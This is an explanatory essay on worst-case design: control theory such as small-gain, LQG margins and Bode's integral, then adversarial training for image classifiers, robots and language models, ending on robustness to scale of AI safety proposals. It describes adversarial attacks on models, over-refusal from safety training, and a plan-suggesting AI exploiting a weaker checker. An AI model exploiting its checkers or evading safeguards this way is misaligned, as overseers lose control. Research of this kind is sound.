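Errors in the model matter because each correction affects the next measurement. If the plant responds more strongly than the engineer expected, a correction may overshoot, and the next one may overshoot by more. A loop is stable if these swings die away.

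To guarantee stability, the engineer separates the loop into a known part, M, which must be stable by itself, and an uncertain part, Δ. Suppose M amplifies any signal by a factor of at most γ, and Δ by at most δ. A signal that goes once round the loop passes through both, so it comes back at most γδ times its original size. If γδ is less than 1, the signal shrinks on each pass, and the passes add up to no more than 1/(1 − γδ) times the original signal. This requirement, γδ < 1, is the small-gain condition, and it guarantees stability for every Δ of size δ or less. That includes Δ = 0, the nominal plant, which matches the model exactly. As with arbitrary faults, the guarantee covers the mild cases because they belong to the set it was designed for.

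Engineers in the 1960s used small-gain tests as sufficient conditions for stability. Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, explains that later researchers showed the condition is also necessary if the loop must stay stable for every error in a particular set. If γδ reaches 1, some error Δ in that set will destabilise the loop, but the real plant may never produce it.

The choice of set can therefore greatly change the calculated error tolerance. *Structured Uncertainties* (Recht, 2026) gives an example with several interacting feedback loops. If the only uncertainty is a single factor that scales every loop equally, the system tolerates errors up to size 2. If the engineer also allows errors that mix the loops in any way, the same plant and controller tolerate errors only up to size 0.004. An engineer who wanted a comfortable margin against the wider set would have to redesign the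 controller, perhaps to handle errors that cannot occur.

### From average-case to worst-case design

Worst-case control became popular after problems emerged with design for the average case. The leading method of the early 1970s was linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which uses a filter to estimate the system's state from noisy measurements, then chooses commands that minimise an average penalty, usually a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. If the model is right, no other controller achieves a lower average penalty. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recall a classified study in which an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas.

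Engineers had some reason to trust these methods. If sensors measure the plant's whole state, so that the controller needs no filter, the optimal controller stays stable when the plant's gain (how strongly it responds to a command) falls by up to half or rises without limit. MIT still teaches a version of this guarantee in *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors*. It was an open question whether any similar guarantee held with a filter. The abstract of Doyle's (1978) *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* is "There are none," and the paper gives a counterexample.

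Doyle's plant has only two state variables. Let m be its true gain divided by the gain the filter assumes, q the weight the engineer puts on errors and σ the intensity of the disturbances. With f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ), the loop can be stable only if

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df).

Since d and f are both greater than 4, this controller never tolerates an increase in gain of more than 6.25 percent. If q and σ are both 60, then d and f are both 10, and a 1 percent increase destabilises it. The tolerance approaches zero as q and σ grow, and Doyle noted that engineers had often increased them in the hope of improving a design.

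One counterexample shows that LQG control has no general guarantee, but many LQG controllers work well. Doyle advised testing the margins of each design. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) contain the same warning, that a controller may work very well when the plant's gain is 1 but be unstable at 0.9 or 1.1. This supports half of Shlegeris's argument for worst-case thinking, that a solution developed for an easy situation may fail in a harder one. Here the harder situation is only a slightly inaccurate model, so ordinary systems could benefit from worst-case design.

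In 1981 George Zames introduced H-infinity control, which minimises the largest amplification at any frequency instead of the average over all frequencies. Researchers later connected it to game theory, with an opponent choosing the disturbance. Doyle admits that planning for "adversarial noise" at the worst frequency would seem misguided, since most real disturbances spread over many frequencies. Engineers accepted this approach because the same measure describes errors in the plant model, which lets them apply the small-gain condition. Doyle writes, "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything."

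By the mid-1990s, Fernando Paganini and others had found ways to avoid part of that compromise. Their methods assume the worst about the system being controlled but treat noise statistically, so an engineer can allow for an inaccurate model without also assuming that the wind will blow at the most damaging frequency.

### What the guarantee costs a mild plant

The cost to an easy case shows up in a very small example. Let x be an error that a controller tries to remove. At each step the controller applies a correction of g times the error, and the plant multiplies that correction by its gain k, so

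x(next) = (1 − kg)x.

The engineer chooses g but knows only that k is between 1 and 10. The error shrinks to zero if kg is between 0 and 2, so any positive g below 0.2 is safe over the whole range. With a very small g, the error shrinks slowly when k = 1, while a g close to 0.2 makes the plant overshoot when k = 10. The best g for the worst case makes the error shrink equally fast at both ends of the range, so 1 − g = 10g − 1. This gives g = 2/11, and the error shrinks to at most 9/11 of its size at each step.

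This is also an example of the small-gain condition. If k is written as 5.5 + 4.5δ, with δ between −1 and 1, then setting g = 2/11 makes the factor 1 − kg equal to −(9/11)δ, which is always smaller than 1 in size. When δ = 0, the plant matches the model in the middle of the range, and the controller removes the error in one step.

When k = 1, however, the controller needs 23 steps to cut the error to 1 percent. Choosing g = 1 would do it in one step, but that is risky if the engineer doesn't know k. With g = 1, the error never shrinks at k = 2 and grows for any larger k, increasing ninefold at every step when k = 10.

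An engineer who can rule out the higher gains doesn't have to accept either the delay or the risk. For gains from 1 to r, the best worst-case choice is g = 2/(1 + r), which gives the following results on the same mild plant.

| Range of k the engineer allows for | Worst-case choice of g | Steps to cut the error to 1% when k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 2/3 | 5 |
| 1 to 10 | 2/11 | 23 |
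| 1 to 100 | 2/101 | 231 |

When the range of possible gains is wide, allowing for gains ten times as high makes the mild plant respond about ten times more slowly. These numbers don't apply to AI safeguards, which have no single parameter like g, though the tradeoff may.

Measuring k would help more than guessing it. In this noiseless example, the engineer can calculate k exactly by comparing the error before and after one step, then set g = 1/k to remove the remaining error at the next step. Real controllers that tune themselves this way are called adaptive. However, Safonov and Fan recount that MIT studies around 1980 found the standard adaptive algorithms to have "vanishingly small robustness". Anyone who replaces a fixed worst-case setting with one that adjusts to the plant must also show that the adjustment is safe.

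### When slowness is a hazard

If x is the temperature error in an office, taking 23 steps instead of one is a minor nuisance. Slow correction is more serious when a disturbance keeps adding to the error. If the disturbance adds w at every step, the error settles at w/(kg), which for k = 1 is 5.5w with the worst-case controller and w with g = 1. Equipment that breaks when the error reaches 3w would therefore break with the worst-case controller. The loop would still be stable, as guaranteed, but the equipment's owner needed the error to stay below 3w.

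Slow correction is also dangerous when the error grows by itself. Suppose it grows by 20 percent per step without control, so that x(next) = (1.2 − kg)x. With k = 1 and g = 2/11, the error still grows by about 2 percent per step. If k can be anywhere from 1 to 10, the loop is sure to be stable only when g is between 0.2 and 0.22. If the error grew by 25 percent per step, no fixed g would work for the whole range. The weaker correction, though it seems cautious, is therefore safe only if the error grows slowly or not at all without control.

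A nuclear reactor's controller may not have time to wait before acting. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein 2003), the published version of a 1989 lecture, gives Stein's simplified interpretation of the Chernobyl accident as a failure of control. At low power, more steam in the reactor's tubes strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. The rules therefore forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts. On the night of the accident, the reactor was at about 200 megawatts, and the operators had withdrawn all but six to eight control rods, although the rules required at least 30. They had also disabled some of the automatic shutdown circuits. When the power began to rise, the automatic controller inserted its three available banks of rods at full speed, which Stein calls "too little control authority, applied too slowly". Stein's estimate of the reactor's instability implies that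 its power was doubling in less than half a second.

The correction at Chernobyl was slow because of the machinery and what the operators had done, not because of a worst-case design. The accident is evidence only of how little time there may be to correct an unstable system. Stein thinks the automatic shutdown would have saved the plant if the operators had left it on.

### Bode's integral

A controller with plenty of time still cannot suppress every disturbance. Disturbances come at many frequencies, from slow drift to fast vibration. The sensitivity S(ω) is the size of a disturbance's effect at frequency ω with feedback, divided by its size without. Where S is below 1 the controller suppresses disturbances, and where S is above 1 it amplifies them. Hendrik Bode, a pioneer of feedback theory, found that for a stable plant and controller

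∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0,

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero upwards. It holds for every controller that stabilises the plant, provided the loop's response falls off quickly enough at high frequencies. If the plant is unstable, the integral equals π times the sum of its growth rates, so amplification outweighs suppression.

Stein compares the controller's designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. Reducing disturbances at some frequencies means amplifying them at others. If a designer halves all disturbances between 0 and 10 radians per second and spreads the resulting amplification evenly between 10 and 40, the controller will amplify disturbances in that higher range by 26 percent. Spreading the amplification thinly over an infinite range would make it harmless, but Stein points out that real hardware behaves predictably only up to some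 limit, which he calls the available bandwidth, so the designer has to place the amplification at frequencies below that limit.

Designers therefore can't design for the worst frequency alone. With no feedback, S equals 1 at every frequency. Any controller that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies pushes S above 1 at others, so for a stable plant, a designer who wanted only the smallest possible peak would switch the controller off. In practice, designers give some frequencies more weight than others. If they give most weight to a rare but severe disturbance, the controller may amplify everyday ones and make the system vibrate more in normal operation. Bode's theorem is about linear feedback loops, so it gives no reason to expect AI safeguards to trade one harm for another at a fixed rate.

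Stein's main case is the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds for efficiency, which left it violently unstable at lower speeds. A pitching error could double in about an eighth of a second. Stein likens flying it by hand to balancing a one-foot stick. Several teams used modern design software to look for a controller that met the military's safety margins, and argued for years about what the others were doing wrong.

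A short calculation would have ended the argument. Let p be the aircraft's growth rate, Ω₁ the frequency up to which the designers want good performance and Ωₐ the available bandwidth. If sensitivity rises steadily up to Ω₁ and then stays level until Ωₐ, Bode's integral puts the peak at

exp[(πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ].

For the X-29, with p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40, the peak is about 1.7. A stable aircraft with the same equipment could have had a peak of 1.08. Requiring good performance up to 10 radians per second instead of 3 would have raised the X-29's peak to about 2.1. The military specification required a 45-degree phase margin, a standard measure of how much extra delay a loop can tolerate. Stein's best version reached 35 degrees, and no team found an acceptable design. The X-29 flew under a special exemption and completed 374 test flights without incident.

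In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer (2025) checked this analysis for NASA against detailed models of the aircraft. He agrees with Stein that the available bandwidth was about 40 radians per second, but Stein attributed the limit to the flexing of the airframe and the speed of the computers, whereas Grauer attributes it to the actuators that move the control surfaces and to the control law itself. The controller's designers had raised the bandwidth from about 25 radians per second by adding compensation, so hardware alone does not determine it. Grauer found Stein's method useful for insight but too imprecise for setting margins, and prefers simulation and direct tests of detailed models. In *At least it's an ethos?*, Recht (2026) similarly argues that real robustness in control generally comes more from engineering expertise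 and years of simulation and pilot programmes than from mathematical rigour.

Grauer also applied the method to the X-59, an aircraft that NASA and Lockheed Martin designed to make a quieter sonic boom. Its engineers had started with the general margins for military aircraft, which allow for an aircraft's whole working life, but had trouble meeting them in parts of the flight range. They then worked out lower requirements for this aircraft and its mission. This seems a reasonable way to handle a generic worst-case standard, although it depends on knowing the mission well.

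Reducing the controller's gain would not have been a safe alternative for either aircraft, because in unstable aircraft of this type too little gain destabilises the loop, as does too much. In one of Grauer's models of the X-29's backup controller, cutting the gain by about 39 percent is enough to destabilise the loop.

A prototype of the Saab Gripen, a fighter about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed on landing in February 1989 during one of its first test flights. The controller commanded the control surfaces to move faster than they could, and the aircraft went into an unstable oscillation. Linear theory leaves out such speed limits, so a loop that is stable for small commands may diverge for slightly larger ones. Saab redesigned the controller, but a second aircraft crashed in 1993 for similar reasons before another redesign succeeded. Stein explains that a designer can allow for slow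 control surfaces by assuming less bandwidth, but Bode's integral then limits disturbance suppression more.

### The dispute over fragile controllers

Robust designs allow for errors in the plant, but many assume that the controller itself is exact. In *Robust, Fragile, or Optimal?* (1997), Lee Keel and Shankar Bhattacharyya took published controllers, including some designed with H-infinity and related worst-case methods, and calculated how much their coefficients could change before the loop became unstable. For a magnetic suspension system, the limit was about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ percent. A controller that sensitive would be almost useless, however well it handled errors in the plant.

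In *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998), Mäkilä objected that the problem was already well known, that the examples were poor, and that engineers could fix the problem by changing either the optimisation criterion or how they implemented the controller. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed with all three objections.

Moreira and Basilio (2007), in *Fragility problem revisited*, found that much of the alarm came from how fragility was measured. The magnetic suspension controller has 14 coefficients, which range in size from about 1,500 to nearly 8 × 10¹⁷. Keel and Bhattacharyya had found the smallest overall change that destabilises the loop, about 1,179, and divided it by the combined size of all the coefficients. The largest coefficients dominate that total, so the result was tiny. But nearly all of the change falls on the smallest coefficient,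 which it alters by 80 percent. When Moreira and Basilio instead let every coefficient vary by the same percentage, the largest variation the loop could tolerate rose to 6.58 percent.

Under their measure, the tolerance of one example, a controller from Doyle and colleagues' textbook, rose only to 0.0377 percent, or 0.14 percent after a correction to its coefficients. Moreira and Basilio blame the goal of the design, which was to tolerate the largest possible increase in the plant's gain. The controller stays stable if the gain rises to almost 3.5 times its expected value, but a fall of less than half a percent destabilises even the corrected version. The designers had allowed only for a stronger plant, so a weaker one was not an easier case for this controller.

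Moreira and Basilio then designed a controller for the same plant by minimising the peak of its sensitivity, which is also an H-infinity criterion. The new controller tolerates changes of 14.2 percent in its coefficients and stays stable for gains between about 0.75 and 1.5 times the expected value. However, it would fail if the plant's gain tripled, which the old controller was designed to handle. The old criterion is therefore a bad choice only if such large increases are unlikely.

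Mäkilä was therefore largely right that the examples were unrepresentative and that better design criteria fix them. *Fragility and robustness of the control system*, by He, Rao and colleagues, also attributes the problem to design criteria that leave out stability margins. The general criticism of worst-case methods fails because one of those methods produced the sturdier controller.

In *Fragility and robustness*, Paattilammi and Mäkilä (1999) accept a weaker form of Keel and Bhattacharyya's warning. They agree that fragility can be a problem when engineers choose the criterion or the implementation carelessly, and add that several standard rules of thumb in robust design may fail to reveal it. In their study of a paper machine, they advise against certain ways of implementing the controller even when a good worst-case method has produced it. A proof that covers every plant in a set does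 not cover rounding errors in the controller unless the engineer includes those errors in the set.

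## Machine-learning models trained against attackers, on ordinary inputs

Control engineers choose a set of possible errors and look for a controller that stays stable for all of them. Machine-learning researchers similarly train models against a set of possible attacks. They can then test the same model on attacked and ordinary inputs, so there are direct measurements of how worst-case design affects easy cases.

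Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures to name what a new picture shows. A classifier that is nearly always right may fail when a picture is changed too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) changed each pixel in an image of a stop gesture by at most 2 steps on a scale of 256, and a robot's vision software read the gesture as an order to start.

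### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to make its average loss, a measure of error, as small as possible. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after an attack on every picture:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, δ a change to the picture, L the loss, and E the average over the training pictures. Δ, the threat model, is the set of changes the attacker may make. It usually contains every change that alters no pixel by more than a budget, ε.

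Training alternates between two steps:

1. An inner search looks for the worst permitted change. It starts from a random change, works out which direction of change in each pixel would raise the loss, moves every pixel slightly that way, trims anything over the budget, and repeats.
2. An outer step adjusts θ so that the model does better on the altered picture.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step with ten rounds of inner search takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

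Δ includes the option of changing nothing, so coverage holds in the sense that a model's accuracy on unaltered pictures can't be lower than its accuracy under the worst attack. Researchers also had reason to hope that adversarial training would improve accuracy on unaltered pictures. Developers often add altered copies of the training pictures, a practice called data augmentation, to teach a model which differences don't matter. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a popular view of adversarial training as the "ultimate" form of data augmentation.

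### The robustness-accuracy trade-off

Tsipras and colleagues tested that expectation on several sets of pictures. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, they got these accuracies, in percent:

| Training budget, in steps out of 255 | Unaltered pictures | Under attack with that budget | Ordinary model under the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 92.2 | – | – |
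| 2 | 89.6 | 69.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 86.5 | 57.8 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 79.6 | 41.9 | 0.0 |

Anyone who expects attacks would choose a model from one of the lower rows. Without an attacker, the model in the last row gets 20.4 percent of answers wrong instead of 7.8 percent. Training on an equal mix of attacked and unaltered pictures recovered some of the lost accuracy, reaching 84.7 percent on unaltered pictures at the largest budget, but it reduced accuracy under attack to 37.6 percent.

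Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts. Natural error counts pictures the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error counts pictures it gets right, but so narrowly that a permitted change flips the answer. In the table above, training with a budget of 8 cuts boundary error from 92.2 to 37.6 percent and raises natural error from 7.8 to 20.4 percent. Only natural error affects users who face no attacker. Zhang and colleagues' training method, TRADES, lets developers choose the balance between the two errors.

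Tsipras and colleagues construct a task in which no training method can remove the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy under attack. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the correct label (+1 or −1) 95 percent of the time, and many weak ones. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Any one of them is nearly useless, but the noise in their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the sign of the average is right about 99.9 percent of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can turn each 0.03 into −0.03, which makes the average wrong about 99.9 percent of the time. The same shift is too small to change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95 percent of the time with or without the attack.

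More generally, if the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with an error rate of at most δ on ordinary inputs has an accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) under this attack. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99 percent accurate on ordinary inputs can't exceed 19 percent under attack. More data wouldn't help, because the weak features really are informative. A classifier that ignores them to resist the attack makes about five errors per hundred ordinary inputs, while one that uses them could make fewer than one.

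Classifying photographs may not require this trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Human vision suggests that a classifier can be both accurate and hard to fool. If so, part of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 comes from the models rather than the task. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that even where such a classifier exists, models may get some of their accuracy from fragile features, and adversarial training stops them from using those features.

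They also found that the training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training pictures, most clearly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Small attacks seldom change the features that identify a digit, so the altered copies served as useful extra examples. As the number of pictures grew, the benefit shrank, and eventually the training reduced accuracy. Robust models were also somewhat easier to understand, because the pixels that most affected their answers matched features that people would pick out.

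### Noise, fog and contrast

Unaltered test pictures are only one kind of ordinary input. Cameras also produce noisy, blurred and badly lit pictures, and it would be reasonable to expect a model trained against the worst small changes to cope better with these. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, checked this with CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test pictures at five levels of severity. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training and AutoAugment, a varied mixture of picture transformations that other researchers had tuned for accuracy on ordinary pictures. Some of the results, in percent correct, were:

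| Pictures | Ordinary | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96 | 87 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 83 | 78 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 76 |
| Contrast | 82 | 77 | 95 |
| Fog | 90 | 73 | 95 |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77 | 81 | 86 |

Adversarial training helped with eight of the corruptions and hurt with seven. Overall, average accuracy rose by about 4 points, but the benchmark's own score, which compares the error on each corruption with the ordinary model's error, was 8 percent worse. The losses were in conditions the ordinary model had handled well, such as fog, where the error rate rose from 10 to 27 percent. To decide whether to use adversarial training, a developer would need to know whether fog or sensor noise will be more common in the camera's images.

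Yin and colleagues explain these results by the scale of the detail affected. Noise mostly disturbs fine detail, while fog and poor contrast alter broad areas of light and dark. Adversarial training teaches a model to rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, so the model does worse when those patterns change. When the researchers added noise of a fixed strength to only the broadest patterns, the ordinary model made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained model did far better when the noise was fine-grained.

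This suggests training on noise with the same mixture of broad and fine patterns as fog. Yin and colleagues tried it, and accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74 to 46 percent. The frequency explanation is therefore incomplete, and training on a disturbance that resembles the real one in an obvious statistical way may not prepare a model for the real one.

AutoAugment beat ordinary training on all but one corruption, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair. It exposes the model to a wider variety of changes, which worked better for ordinary use, though it gives no protection against a worst case.

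Coverage doesn't apply to ordinary changes outside the small set that an attacker searches for the worst case, however thorough the search. Fog, for example, can change a pixel by dozens of steps, while the usual limit for an attacker on CIFAR-10 is 8.

### Models that ignore changes that matter

Enlarging the set until it includes ordinary disturbances can also let in changes that alter the correct answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed that this happens when the perturbation budget is large enough, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. On MNIST, changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5, but a model trained to give the same answer throughout the set will still classify it as a 3.

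A model trained against smaller changes may be fooled by a somewhat larger one that leaves the digit as it was. The difficulty comes from measuring changes by their size in pixels, which doesn't match what people see. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure that always matches human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

They then tested a model with a mathematical proof that its accuracy on the MNIST test digits cannot fall below 87 percent when an attacker changes each pixel by up to 0.4, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit. For 88 percent of them, at least 70 percent of human judges agreed on a new digit. The model agreed with the judges on only 12 percent of the 50. The proof is correct, but it guarantees accuracy against the original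 labels, and a user wants to know which digit the edited image shows. The guarantee therefore fails one of the conditions for coverage, that the harm bounded is the harm users care about.

Less extreme defences had the same weakness. On digits altered by up to 0.4 that people read differently from the originals, an undefended model agreed with people 51 percent of the time, while five defended models agreed between 8 and 27 percent of the time. All six scored 99 percent on unaltered digits, so a routine test would not have revealed any difference. Models can score well despite this weakness because the MNIST digits are so tidy. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether an MNIST digit is an 8, and small changes hardly affect that number, but people don't recognise an 8 by its number of bright pixels.

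The experiment is good evidence that a defence can create a new weakness. But the altered digits were themselves attacks, and ordinary handwriting may seldom produce anything like them, so the experiment is poor evidence of how often ordinary users would notice. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits reduced the weakness, but models trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one. The problem also occurs with other images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about 10 percent of the CIFAR-10 pictures a standard attack produces against their best model no longer fit their original labels.

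### New errors in robots

Classification errors are harmless in a benchmark but can cause harm when a robot acts on them. Lechner and colleagues built a robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre. One neural network uses camera images to recognise the gestures that switch the robot on and off, and another converts laser distance scans into motor commands.

Three versions of the gesture network, trained against input changes of up to 0, 1 and 2 steps out of 255, each ran through seven scenarios, such as standing idle or facing into direct sunlight. Their misread gestures switched the robot on or off without an order 2, 2 and 18 times, respectively. People can't see a change of 2 steps, so even very modest protection added 16 unwanted switches.

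For the following network, they used a stricter method, which proves that the trained network never chooses to drive forward when the scan shows an obstacle within 20 centimetres. Level 1 applies this rule when three neighbouring laser rays are that short, level 2 applies it when a single ray is, and level 3 also covers a wider range of readings from the other rays. With ordinary training, the robot completed all seven navigation scenarios. It completed five at level 1, four at level 2 and none at level 3.

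Lechner and colleagues could construct a scan that made the ordinary network drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead, and the guarantee made the protected networks immune to this attack. But no such scan occurred in the seven scenarios, where protection brought failures of its own.

They also propose a theory of where the new errors appear. A transient error is an isolated wrong answer among correct ones, a conditional error affects one region of inputs, and a systematic error affects all inputs. Their method trains the network until the worst loss inside the protected region is below a threshold. If the network can't fit all the data that well, the remaining error must lie outside that region and, under some further assumptions, close to its edge. Consistent with this, the robot at levels 1 and 2 failed only while driving forward, in situations close to those the rule covers.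 The gesture network, whose protected regions are tiny and scattered over all the data, made mistakes in every scenario.

This was one robot with a few thousand training examples, and better methods soon became available. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tried five of them on 456 models. In a driving simulator, most of the ordinary models completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road, while no model trained with a large perturbation budget could drive safely. Training included no autumn or night driving, and in those conditions adversarial training made every type of model worse, especially in autumn. Users might have hoped that extra robustness would help in unfamiliar conditions like these.

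A result in the same study favours adversarial training. On a new set of gesture pictures, the largest model, with 304 million parameters, scored 85.9 percent after ordinary training and 88.9 percent after adversarial training with one of the newer methods. Results varied by about 3 points between repeated runs, so the improvement may be chance, but accuracy did not fall. But a smaller model with ordinary training scored 94.1 percent, so a developer who expected no attacks would have chosen that one.

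### Larger models and more data

Larger training runs have since narrowed the trade-off for pictures, though not evenly. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP, a type of model that matches pictures with captions, against attacks from the start, on a web-scale collection of pictures. Earlier teams had briefly retrained a finished CLIP model against attacks, which badly damaged its performance on unusual pictures. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Wang and colleagues' model and two undefended ones.

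| Test | OpenAI's CLIP | OpenCLIP | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 76.6 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| Sketches | 61.0 | 59.6 | 68.3 |
| ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs | 77.5 | 46.5 | 46.1 |
| EuroSAT satellite pictures | 61.4 | 62.3 | 37.8 |

Under attack, OpenAI's model scores zero on ImageNet and the defended model scores 60 percent. The defended model's large deficit on ImageNet-A probably has little to do with the defence, because the undefended OpenCLIP does equally badly and OpenAI trained on private data that seem to suit that test. It is harder to rule out the defence as the cause of the deficit on satellite pictures, where both undefended models do much better. The defended model is also larger than the others and was trained on different data, which may account for its lead on sketches. This comparison doesn't show how an undefended model of the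 same size, trained on the same pictures, would have done.

Some of the loss in performance on ordinary inputs returned when Wang and colleagues put their model into an assistant that answers questions about pictures and trained the assistant against attacks as well. On a test of whether it reports objects that aren't there, an assistant built on OpenAI's CLIP scored 85.9. Theirs scored 84.8 before this second round of adversarial training and 83.0 after the strongest version. These losses are small given how much protection the training adds, but a user who faces no attacker still gets an assistant that performs slightly worse. Wang and colleagues also note that adversarial training often needs five to ten times as much additional computing.

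Increasing training data or model size alone also makes models better at handling ordinary disturbances. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli (2025) tested 36 vision models on noise, masks, corruptions and changes of style. Ten times as much training data lowered the failure rate by 3.2 percent on average, and a tenfold larger model lowered it by 13.4 percent. Adversarial training of one model type helped with changes of structure but not of colour. Yin and colleagues had found a similarly uneven result six years earlier.

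Protection against the attacks themselves remains far from complete. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and predicted that further scaling would level off near 90 percent, roughly how well people do on the altered pictures. Getting there would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a reason in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They estimated that a picture can vary in about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 independent ways while a standard classifier remains confident that it shows, say, a cat. Real photographs of one kind of object vary in roughly 20, so the classifier also accepts a vast number of pictures that look like noise to people. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted a narrower range, but even the best remained far from human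 perception. Cameras almost never produce these noise-like pictures, so a classifier can have this fault and still be very accurate in everyday use.

### Language models

Attacks on language models add or rewrite text instead of altering pixels. Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024), in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, trained models with up to about a billion parameters on tasks such as spotting spam, while an attacker appended ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to each text. Larger models more quickly learned to resist the attack. After training against randomly chosen tokens, only the larger models also resisted a stronger attack that searched for the most damaging tokens. Larger models may therefore learn something more general than the attacks they train on, but this is evidence of transfer between attacks, not from attacks to everyday mistakes.

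Ordinary ability seems to survive safety training against attacks fairly well. *AdvChain* (2025) describes such training for models that reason step by step before answering. Two models changed as follows, in percent correct:

| Test | DeepSeek-R1-7B, before and after | Qwen3-4B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | 92.8 → 93.4 | 97.0 → 96.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 51.3 → 49.3 | 71.4 → 69.5 |
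| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.6 → 36.5 | 53.0 → 52.4 |

Five of the six scores fell, but by no more than 2 points. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, 2 points is less than one problem. These losses are much smaller than the loss on CIFAR-10. However, the two kinds of training are not equivalent, because nobody has proved anything about how these language models behave under the worst possible prompt.

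Developers also try to limit the side effects of training against attackers. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly disables whatever a model uses to refuse harmful requests, so the model must learn additional ways to refuse. This could damage its ordinary behaviour or teach it to refuse everything, so the training also includes harmless prompts with helpful answers. Refusing harmless requests is the best-known side effect of safety training, but it may be avoidable, since *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation across 21 models between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones.

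The narrow attack set is a problem for language models too. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and a harmful answer can begin in very many ways. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that current adversarial training makes a sample refusal more likely and, in one common version, makes the next token of a sample harmful answer less likely. The training affects all other answers only indirectly. A model may therefore almost always refuse from the first word, yet complete a harmful answer once it has begun one in a way the training left out. An attacker can search for such openings, but a model might also produce one because it misread the request, and this training gives no assurance that it would then stop.

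## Safeguards that work only if the system is capable enough

Some safeguards rely on the abilities of the system they protect against. For example, an AI may have to predict what people would approve of, or find the flaw in another AI's argument. A superintelligence could presumably do these things well, but a weaker system may do them badly, and then the safeguard can fail even though nobody is trying to defeat it. A Faraday cage doesn't have this weakness, because it blocks radio signals regardless of how capable the computer inside it is.

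### Robustness to scale

In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) asks whether a safety proposal still works when the AI's capabilities change. A proposal is robust to scaling up if it doesn't depend on the AI being too weak to cause trouble, a requirement it shares with the Omnipotence Test. It is robust to scaling down if it doesn't depend on the AI being powerful enough. For an AI with several parts, a proposal is robust to relative scale if it doesn't depend on the parts being about equally powerful. For example, if one part suggests plans and another checks them for problems, a suggester that improves faster than the checker may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

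His example of a failure to scale down is an AI that predicts people's reactions and takes only actions it predicts they would approve of. If the predictions are perfect, the AI never does anything people would have rejected. If they are slightly wrong, the errors can multiply. Suppose the AI predicts a manager who relies on an engineer, who relies on somebody else, and so on through 100 predictions. If each prediction is right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain is right only 37 percent of the time. For the chain to be right 99 percent of the time, each prediction must be right about 99.99 percent of the time.

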